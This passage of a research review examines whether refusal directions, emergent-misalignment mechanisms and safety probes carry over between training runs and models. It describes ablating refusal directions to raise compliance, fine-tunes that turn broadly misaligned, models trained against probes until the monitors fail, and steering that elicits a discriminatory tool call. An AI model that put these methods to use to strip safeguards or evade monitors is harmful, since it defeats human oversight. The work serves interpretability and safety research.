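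The form of the refusal examples may explain why a single direction has so much influence. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, analysed how training on the first token of a refusal changes the final activation $h$. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_h \ell = Wp - w_r,$$

where $p$ contains the model's current probabilities for the next token, $W$ contains one output vector for each token, and $w_r$ is the vector for the token that opens the refusal. Training moves the activation in the opposite direction, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal in the data starts with the same word, all the examples push towards the same vector.

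Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread. For the opening tokens, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token, and 10 if ten opening tokens are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, the activation changes caused by the opening tokens partly matched the refusal direction. More varied opening tokens were associated with a higher stable rank, and removing one direction then weakened refusal less.

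The match was only partial, and the study covers one small model, but the result may explain why separately trained models can each have an influential refusal direction without sharing its coordinates. All 150 models in Chang and colleagues' main comparison learned from the same refusals, but each pretraining run has its own output vector for the word that opens them. One could test this explanation by post-training several base models on refusals with varied openings, then checking whether one number per prompt still accounts for half of the difference between runs.

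Even a very small difference in pretraining can affect how refusal responds to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly trained model and gave each different text for its final 500 million tokens, between 0.1% and 1% of the amount the model had already seen. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general capability and instruction following. The same further post-training, whether DPO or reinforcement learning, then led to very different results. Safety-related text had a protective effect only if it came in the final stretch of pretraining.

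Lu and colleagues' result shows that a similar refusal rate after fine-tuning is weak evidence that two models will still behave alike after the next round of training. Their branches differed in their data, so the result does not show that a new seed would have the same delayed effect.

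## Emergent misalignment across fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so researchers have more runs to compare for emergent misalignment than for refusal. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on insecure code, and Edward Turner and co-authors later did so with harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. If all these fine-tunes become misaligned through one mechanism, a researcher could find it in one model and look for it in the rest. Studies disagree on whether the mechanism is shared, and nearly all the evidence that it is comes from fine-tunes that share a base model.

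Most of the studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a $d \times d$ matrix $W$, $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, so the correction's output spans at most $r$ directions. The rank $r$ is often 32.

### How reliably the behaviour appears

Many fine-tuned models don't develop emergent misalignment, so they can't share a mechanism for it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with several seeds each and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. Larger models were more susceptible. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with five LoRA seeds. Four runs produced broad misalignment, while the fifth gave misaligned answers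 0.12% of the time, the same rate as its secure-code control.

Harmful advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. In the same 32B model, bad medical advice led to 25% misaligned answers, compared with under 5% for insecure code. The rate also depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues' rate of 20% for GPT-4o fell to 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Some models with similar overall rates of misalignment misbehaved in very different ways.

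### Similar directions in different fine-tunes

The main evidence for a common mechanism comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025), which computed a difference-of-means direction for misalignment in several LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each trained on different harmful data. The cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

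Removing one fine-tune's misalignment direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two fine-tunes trained on different data with different LoRA settings reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. This is good evidence that the three models depend on a similar coarse variable, but it doesn't identify the components that compute it. Soligo and co-authors also noted that finding one effective direction does not rule out a more complex representation.

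### Three shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components. They made three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and treated each one as follows:

1. They computed a difference-of-means direction $v$ from the fine-tune's activations on 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers.
2. They ran the original model on the same prompts, replaced one head's output with the fine-tune's, and measured how far the state at layer 23 turned towards $v$:
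$$R = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, v) - \cos(h_{\text{original}}, v).$$
3. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the five with the highest scores.

| Fine-tune | Five highest-ranked heads (layer:head) |
|---|---|
| Medical | 21:4, 21:1, 20:8, 17:3, 18:3 |
| Financial | 21:1, 21:4, 19:13, 18:3, 22:3 |
| Sports | 21:1, 21:4, 18:3, 18:0, 21:3 |

Heads 21:1, 21:4 and 18:3 appear in every list. Three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average, so the overlap is not chance. But it may not be specific to misalignment, because these heads could shift the state in much the same way after any fine-tuning on advice. Ranking the heads of a model fine-tuned on good medical advice would test that.

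Next, they replaced the outputs of the five selected heads with those of the same heads in the original model while each fine-tuned model generated its answers. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered fine-tune | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
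| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter in the financial and sports fine-tunes. The evidence is weaker for the medical fine-tune, where replacing them left more than half of the misalignment, and the 95% interval for the advantage over replacing random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. Each rate comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The experiment replaced all five heads in each list together, so it doesn't show how much the three shared ones contribute.

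A transplant experiment tested the shared heads alone. Haseeb and Tahir took the outputs of these three heads from one fine-tune, the donor, and put them into another, the target. They then measured the target's preference score $S$ for fixed misaligned answers over aligned ones. The recovery is

$$\frac{S_{\text{donor heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}},$$

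where "original heads" means that the three outputs come from the model before fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect as the target's own. The financial fine-tune, for example, had an average score of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original heads and −0.037 with the medical fine-tune's heads. That gives 0.070 / 0.120, or 0.58, close to the 0.59 that results from averaging the ratios for each prompt.

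| Donor | Medical target | Financial target | Sports target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 0.59 (0.42 to 0.81) | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.08) |
| Financial | 1.10 (0.74 to 1.47) | – | 1.04 (0.76 to 1.34) |
| Sports | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.67) | 0.98 (0.79 to 1.18) | – |

Five of the six 95% intervals include 1, but they are wide, and the ratios for single prompts range from 0.02 to 2.73. On one of the nine prompts, the shared heads made the misaligned answer less likely in all three fine-tunes, and every transplant shifted the score in that same unusual direction. A donor that pushed every answer towards misalignment would have shifted it the other way.

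The medical fine-tune generated all the fixed answers, which may favour it. The three runs also used the same seed, so their LoRA matrices may have started from identical random values, which could explain some of the agreement between heads. Repeating the runs with different seeds would take little compute.

### Where the agreement breaks down

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). After fine-tuning on one combination, misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. Haseeb and Tahir's medical, financial and sports datasets all share the task of giving advice, so they are less varied than their topics suggest and are an easy test of whether different data lead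 to the same mechanism.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made a harder comparison by including code. They computed misalignment directions in fine-tunes of OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, some of them trained on advice or chat data that the researchers had rewritten as programming exercises with the same content.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
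|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The ablation result is the clearest evidence against a universal misalignment direction. The OLMo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction derived from the insecure-code fine-tune raised it to 15.28%.

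It isn't clear why the rate rose. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing one should hardly change the activations along the other. The code direction may help restrain misalignment in the medical model, or removing it may put the network into a state it never normally reaches. Removing an unrelated direction that accounts for as much of the activations would help distinguish these explanations.

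Drake and Eberstadt also found that removing a direction borrowed from a code fine-tune did not reduce misalignment in a medical fine-tune, though it did no harm in their experiment. Their medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Removing its own direction at the most effective layers reduced this to 9.8%.

They also question what a high cosine similarity means. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two differences of means can look alike only because both have large components along the high-variance directions. For example, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, dividing by these gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. This rescaling, called whitening, reduced the cosine between Drake and Eberstadt's financial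 and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest whitened cosine between any two of their four datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice. Directions from different seeds on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so changing the dataset altered the direction far more than changing the seed.

Soligo and co-authors' ablation results remain valid regardless of whitening, because an ablation removes the direction in the network's ordinary coordinates. But whitening does mean that a raw cosine similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it appears.

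The training method also affects how often misalignment appears. After training on the same insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The LoRA updates wrote along the misalignment direction 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it relies on a misalignment direction the model already has.

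These results are evidence that LoRA fine-tunes on harmful advice partly share a mechanism, but not that fine-tunes on insecure code share it too.

### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, that alone would explain any agreement between fine-tunes of that model. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by looking for a representation of the speaker's character before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description.

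Nadaf summarised these differences with four perpendicular directions in each of four subject areas. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ contain the directions for two areas, the overlap between them is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\|U_1^\top U_2\|_F^2,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0008 for random ones in this model. The average was 0.51, so the areas largely share a persona subspace. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across areas (0.80), but the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.18 with the shared style subspace.

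The interventions gave these results:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from activations only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | 1.6% more with a random subspace |
| Remove it from weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |
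| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% | None with a random vector |

The gradient result seems odd at first. If the weights can't learn to write along the subspace, how does the model still end up misaligned? The two operations are

$$h' = h - UU^\top h \qquad \text{and} \qquad G' = G - UU^\top G,$$

where $G$ is the gradient for a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream. Removing the subspace from every gradient keeps $U^\top W$ at its original value. But what the matrix writes along the subspace is $U^\top W x$, and the input $x$ can still change because earlier layers learn to write along other directions. The old weights then turn the new input into a different position in the persona subspace. Removing the subspace from the activations blocks this route as well.

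This algebra shows how the result is possible, but Nadaf did not identify the mechanism that the trained model used. The activation and gradient experiments also trained different sets of weight matrices, so each can be compared only with its own baseline.

The drop to 0.0% is less specific than it looks, because the fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data (its score for this fell from 0.902 to zero). Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. The random subspace is also a weak control, just as a random direction is for refusal. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model, by contrast, removing a single misalignment direction throughout LoRA training reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned to write insecure code.

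Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the trained model probably has other ways to produce it. Results from Drake and Eberstadt also suggest this. They built a persona direction from contrasting prompts, without using a misaligned fine-tune. Adding this direction made three models misaligned. Removing it from the medical fine-tune did not reduce misalignment, although removing that model's own direction did. The persona direction was therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but there was no evidence that the fine-tuned model depended on it. The test was imperfect because it intervened at the last layer, where little computation remains to disrupt.

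Li and colleagues doubt that an evil persona explains emergent misalignment. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts whose activations were closer to the training data before fine-tuning led to more harmful answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that activations before fine-tuning could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts in alignment scores afterwards. A general persona may contribute to the behaviour, but it doesn't account for which prompts lead to misaligned answers. The starting model's representation of each prompt also matters.

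Persona directions can appear very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy after 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and could still use them to steer the finished chat model. The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Similar results in Apertus-8B suggest that such directions are common, but the study covers only one run of each model, so it can't show whether a second run would produce the same ones.

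### Many fine-tunes, one base model

Soligo and co-authors, Haseeb and Tahir, and Nadaf all found agreement between fine-tunes of a single model. Those fine-tunes inherited the same coordinates, the same heads in the same positions and the same persona subspace, so they are not independent training runs. Three such fine-tunes therefore count as only one observation of whether a new pretraining run would lead to the same mechanism.

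Fine-tunes of one base model can resemble each other because they share that base. For refusal, two post-trainings of one base model have nearly the same refusal direction and weaknesses, while separate pretraining runs differ much more in both. A shared base does not explain differences between fine-tunes, however, such as those between the directions of the medical and insecure-code fine-tunes in Li and colleagues' study, which also shared a base model.

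Drake and Eberstadt came closer to an independent test by adding a misalignment direction from one checkpoint to another that "shares only pretraining" with it. The second checkpoint then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But both checkpoints come from the same pretraining run, so shared pretraining remains a confound.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared separately pretrained models. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code, then used linear maps to transfer each model's activation direction to the others. Syed measured how many of 115 non-coding prompts led to answers containing code, which is not the same as broad misalignment.

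Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this number by 21 to 51, while random directions of the same size did almost nothing in three of the four models (Qwen, Llama and Ministral). Mapped directions from other models reduced it by 13 to 46 in half of the pairs, but random or perpendicular directions of the same size worked about as well. Random directions therefore had little effect at one size and a large effect at another in those three models. The mapped directions may have worked simply because they were large enough to disrupt the model. The results provide no evidence of a shared direction and no good evidence against one. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so even a clear failure to transfer would not have shown how a new seed affects the direction.

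A better experiment would start from several base models that differ only in their pretraining seed, give them the same post-training, and fine-tune each one on several advice datasets with several seeds. Two explanations then make different predictions about how closely the mechanisms agree:

| Pair of fine-tunes | Agreement comes from the shared base | Harmful advice leads any base to the same mechanism |
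|---|---|---|
| Same base and data, new fine-tuning seed | High | High |
| Same base, different advice data | High | High |
| Different pretraining run, same data | Low | High |
| Different pretraining run, different advice data | Low | High |

Existing studies cover the first two rows, where the explanations predict the same results. Only the last two rows can distinguish between them. The runs could also share a direction after rotation but compute it with different heads, which would be an intermediate result.

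As with refusal, a researcher would have to rotate directions between the pretraining runs before comparing them, and match heads by what they do before transplanting them. The researcher should also fine-tune each base model on good advice, to show which changes come from fine-tuning in general. Extracting a persona subspace from each base model before fine-tuning would also test Nadaf's account. If the account is right, each run's subspace should predict the direction its own fine-tunes take.

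Chang and colleagues have released 1-billion-parameter chat models from three pretraining seeds per data recipe, which is most of what this experiment requires. Fine-tuning three of these models on each of three advice datasets, with two seeds per combination, would take only 18 short LoRA runs. The main risk is that models this small may not become misaligned often enough to study. Haseeb and Tahir obtained high rates of misalignment with advice data at 3 billion parameters, so a pilot on one of the 1-billion-parameter models would be worth running first. If the pilot failed, someone would have to pretrain a larger model several times, which would cost far more than all the fine-tuning.

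## Reusing a probe, monitor or edit after retraining

When a developer replaces a model, a team with a working tool for the old model can reuse the tool, refit it on the new model, or start again by looking for a new explanation of the behaviour. A probe or monitor keeps working as long as the activations still predict the property it detects, but a steering vector or edit works only if the behaviour still depends on the state it changes.

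The team can easily use labelled prompts to test whether the old direction still predicts the behaviour. To test whether the behaviour still depends on that direction, they can remove it from the new model's activations and calculate $T$, the ratio Chang and colleagues used to compare a borrowed refusal direction with a model's own. This comparison is only meaningful if removing a direction fitted on the new model has an effect.

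| What changed | What may carry over | What to refit | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | Directions, and lists of heads as a first guess | Thresholds and steering strengths | Remove the old direction without rotating it |
| Pretraining run, with the same data and architecture | Directions, after a rotation | The rotation, thresholds, strengths and lists of heads | Remove the rotated direction, then repeat with a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts |
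| Architecture or size | Directions, through a linear map | The map, layer, thresholds and strengths | Steer with and remove the mapped direction, then repeat with mapped random directions |

### New post-training on the same base model

Probes often still work after post-training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs). On the base models, the probes had an AUC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) between 0.88 and 0.93. On the successors, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

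The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had meanwhile rotated by 17° to 35°. In the distilled models, a simple calculation from the angle suggests the probe should keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the two groups. It actually kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was along directions the probe ignores. The angle was therefore a poor guide to whether the probe still worked.

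The old alarm threshold may be wrong even when AUC is stable. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes' false alarm rate was 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Tsatsos ran no interventions, so the results don't show whether refusal in the successors depends on what the probes detect.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned a model to detect when someone had altered its activations. A linear map predicted how such a change would carry through the network about equally well before and after fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of 0.79 and 0.83. But the fine-tuned model detected nothing when the change predicted from the original model was added to its activations. It responded only to the change predicted from its own activations.

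A probe is least likely to still work on a retrained model if the developer used it in training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a frozen probe shifted their activations until it no longer worked. Probes updated during training rotated by up to about 90°. Anyone reusing a monitor on a new model should ask whether the developer trained against it, and refit it if so.

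Reusing an edit to particular attention heads calls for more caution than reusing a direction. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and repeatedly measured how much each connection mattered to a task. The important attention components changed much more than the important MLP components, even on a task the model already performed with over 85% accuracy. Some of this difference may be noise in the circuit search, since the attention results also agreed less between samples of the same data. Still, heads identified in the old model should be treated as candidates to ablate again in the retrained one.

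### A new pretraining run on the same data

After a new pretraining run, an old direction has to be rotated before it can be reused, as the refusal experiments showed, and an edit to particular heads requires searching for the right heads again. The rotation should be computed from prompts similar to those the tool will be used on.

For tools other than refusal directions, the closest evidence comes from models of different sizes in one family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps between such models. A probe transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred less reliably from a 2-billion to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, working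 well for some languages and poorly for others. The successful transfer of one vector is therefore weak evidence that another will transfer, even between the same two models.

### A new architecture or size

Activations in two different architectures usually have different numbers of dimensions, so a rotation is not enough. Researchers instead run both models on the same prompts and fit a map

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

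Probes and steering vectors need different versions of this map. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, but the second is 10 times larger. A steering vector $(1, 1)$ in A has to become $(1, 10)$ in B to make the same change. A probe that adds the two numbers in A has to become $(1, 0.1)$ in B to give the same score. In general, a steering vector is multiplied by $M$, while a probe is multiplied by the transpose of a map fitted from B to A. The two versions are the same when the map is a pure rotation, which is why the distinction doesn't arise between two runs of one architecture.

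*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applied both rules to a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, with maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUC exaggerates this gap because it compresses differences near its maximum, but the probes still did better in nine of the 12 on a scale without that problem. An edit may therefore transfer poorly even when a monitor transfers well.

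Even within one model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with a difference of means, when both affected unrelated text equally. Someone who needs both a monitor and an edit should fit them separately.

Oozeer and co-authors showed in 2025 that steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) could be transferred between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained each map between models on data from the task. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how much the choice of training data matters, using 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They added a transferred refusal direction to the target model's activations on harmless requests and compared the rise in refusals with the rise from the target's own direction.

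| Prompts used to fit the map | Share of the target's own effect |
|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% |
| The same, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions | 102% |

Random directions sent through the general map recovered almost nothing. Sixteen instructions of each kind were enough to reach 102%.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences by coverage. They fit the map by ridge regression, which penalises large entries with a weight $\lambda$. If the prompts' squared variation along some direction adds up to $s^2$, the map preserves a share

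$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}$$

of whatever part of the tool lies along it. This is 90% when $s^2$ is nine times $\lambda$ and 10% when it is a ninth of $\lambda$. A coverage score for the whole tool needs no labels from the target. When it was at least 0.95, refusal directions recovered 99% of the effect on average, and when it was below 0.8, they recovered 4%.

The 102%, which they take as evidence that the models share a mechanism, is weaker evidence than it looks. A map fitted on harmful and harmless instructions learns where each group lies in the target model. Applying the map to the source model's difference of means can therefore return the target's own difference of means, regardless of how the source model uses its direction. The 54% is more informative because that map was fitted without the harmful instructions.

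Transferring the refusal direction recovered 102%, but it didn't save any work. A direction built directly in the target model from the same 32 instructions recovered 97%, so refitting is simpler for refusal. Transfer is more useful when labels are scarce. A sentiment probe transferred using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one trained on ten labelled reviews.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fitting their maps only on harmless prompts. They transferred directions for unsafe tool use from smaller models to larger ones, up to 70 billion parameters, and report that the interventions still worked. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model refused to exclude job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, but proposed the tool call to do so when they added a direction from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. They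 had to choose the layer and strength again for each large model. For Llama, the best layer was about four-fifths of the way through the small model but almost at the end of the large one.

Measuring how well a map fits is a poor substitute for testing the tool. Across 20 pairs of models, *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a map's fit and how often the transplanted activations corrected the target model's answers. Mapped vectors can also work even when their cosine similarity to the target's own vectors is low. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), mapped emotion vectors steered their targets selectively even where that similarity was only 0.18 to 0.29.

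### Training a mechanism into a chosen place

Developers could avoid some of this work by deciding during training where a mechanism will sit. Interchange intervention training, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), starts with a high-level causal model and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. During training, the software swaps the states of those parts between inputs and penalises the network when its output differs from the high-level prediction:

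$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}.$$

If the second term reaches zero, the high-level model correctly predicts every swap in the training set. A developer could assign "this request is harmful" to the same coordinates in every run. But correct predictions aren't guaranteed on untested inputs, which are likely to include jailbreaks.

Gradient routing controls which parts of the network learn from which data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) replace an activation $a$ during training with

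$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}$ leaves the value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The output is the same for any mask $m$, but where $m = 0$ the example can't update the weights that produced $a$. They trained a 303-million-parameter model so that predictions of the word "California" could update only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, adding a single number to that coordinate made the model write about California. Related words such as "Sacramento" had become associated with it too, although nobody had routed them there.

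This can harm the model's performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised text to certain neurons, and the model performed worse than a normally trained one even before those neurons were removed. Removing them did further damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) masks the gradients of weights instead of activations, which disrupts the rest of training less. Nadaf's persona experiment is another reason for caution, because keeping a subspace out of the weight gradients did not prevent misalignment.

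*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts with a finished model and repeatedly removes the least important connections for one behaviour, then trains a small LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs using the remaining connections. It undoes any removal that harms the behaviour or general performance too much. Across four simple tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those found by the best standard method in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so the gain came mostly from changing the model.

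Small circuits can be checked exhaustively, which is impossible for large ones. Senthil Kumar tested every possible subset of connections in 19 small circuits and found that 11 had no unnecessary connections. But these circuits describe the adapted model, which can differ from the original. On the "Mary and John" task, a swap based on the published explanation changed the answer as predicted in 64.5% of cases before condensation and 93% after, so the adapted model matches that explanation more closely than the original did.

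With condensation, the search also determines where the circuit is, so two training runs could produce different small circuits. None of the tasks concerned safety, and the experiments didn't test whether a condensed circuit survives further fine-tuning.

### An illustrative audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A team monitors a chat model by reading its position $V$ along a refusal direction at layer 16. A low $V$ on a harmful request means the model is likely to comply. The developer then pretrains the model again with a new seed and repeats the post-training.

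The team sets its rules before testing anything. It will reuse the rotated old direction if its AUC for predicting compliance is within 0.03 of a newly fitted direction's and $T$ is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it will use the new direction, provided that removing it raises compliance by at least 50 percentage points. If removing it has a smaller effect, the team will start again. The tests use 200 harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, with 20 responses to each. The new model normally complies 20% of the time.

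| Direction | AUC | Compliance after removal | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, unchanged | 0.51 | 21% | 0.01 |
| Old, rotated | 0.90 | 44% | 0.34 |
| Newly fitted | 0.92 | 90% | 1 |
| Control of similar size | 0.53 | 22% | 0.03 |

The rotated direction passes the prediction test, so a team that ran only that test would have kept it. But removing it has only a third of the effect of removing the new direction. With 200 prompts, the standard error of each compliance rate is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The rotated direction mostly tracks something that accompanies refusal, and a new jailbreak could change one without the other.

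The team also checks whether $V$ is still an adequate summary. It takes harmful requests that the new model refuses, replaces the state at layer 16 with the state from a matched harmless request, and then restores $V$ to its value on the harmful request. The model still refuses 86% of them, compared with 88% for the old model. A result of 40% would have meant that refusal now depends heavily on something else, and the team would have had to start again despite the good AUC.

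The team decides to refit. The old threshold would have raised false alarms on 9% of the requests the model refuses, so they set a new one that lowers this to 2%, then check it on prompts they haven't used before.

### When only one training run exists

Large models are expensive to train, so a developer may pretrain each one only once. The developer can still post-train the base model several times with different seeds, but this tests only whether the mechanism survives new post-training. Branching from a late pretraining checkpoint and changing the order of the remaining data tests slightly more, although the branches share most of their pretraining.

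To estimate the effect of a new pretraining seed, the team could pretrain several small models on the same data recipe with different seeds, but it would have to assume that the large model varies about as much. Public models from other families are a harder test. If a tool works on them through a map fitted without examples of the behaviour, a new seed is less likely to break it. A failure is harder to interpret, because it could be due to differences between families that a new seed would not introduce.

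Without such evidence, the team should limit its claim to the checkpoint it tested and keep everything needed to repeat the work, including the prompts, labels, control directions and pass marks. These will probably still be useful after the vector stops working. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, 32 saved instructions were enough to rebuild a refusal direction in a new model, so most of the remaining work would be validation.
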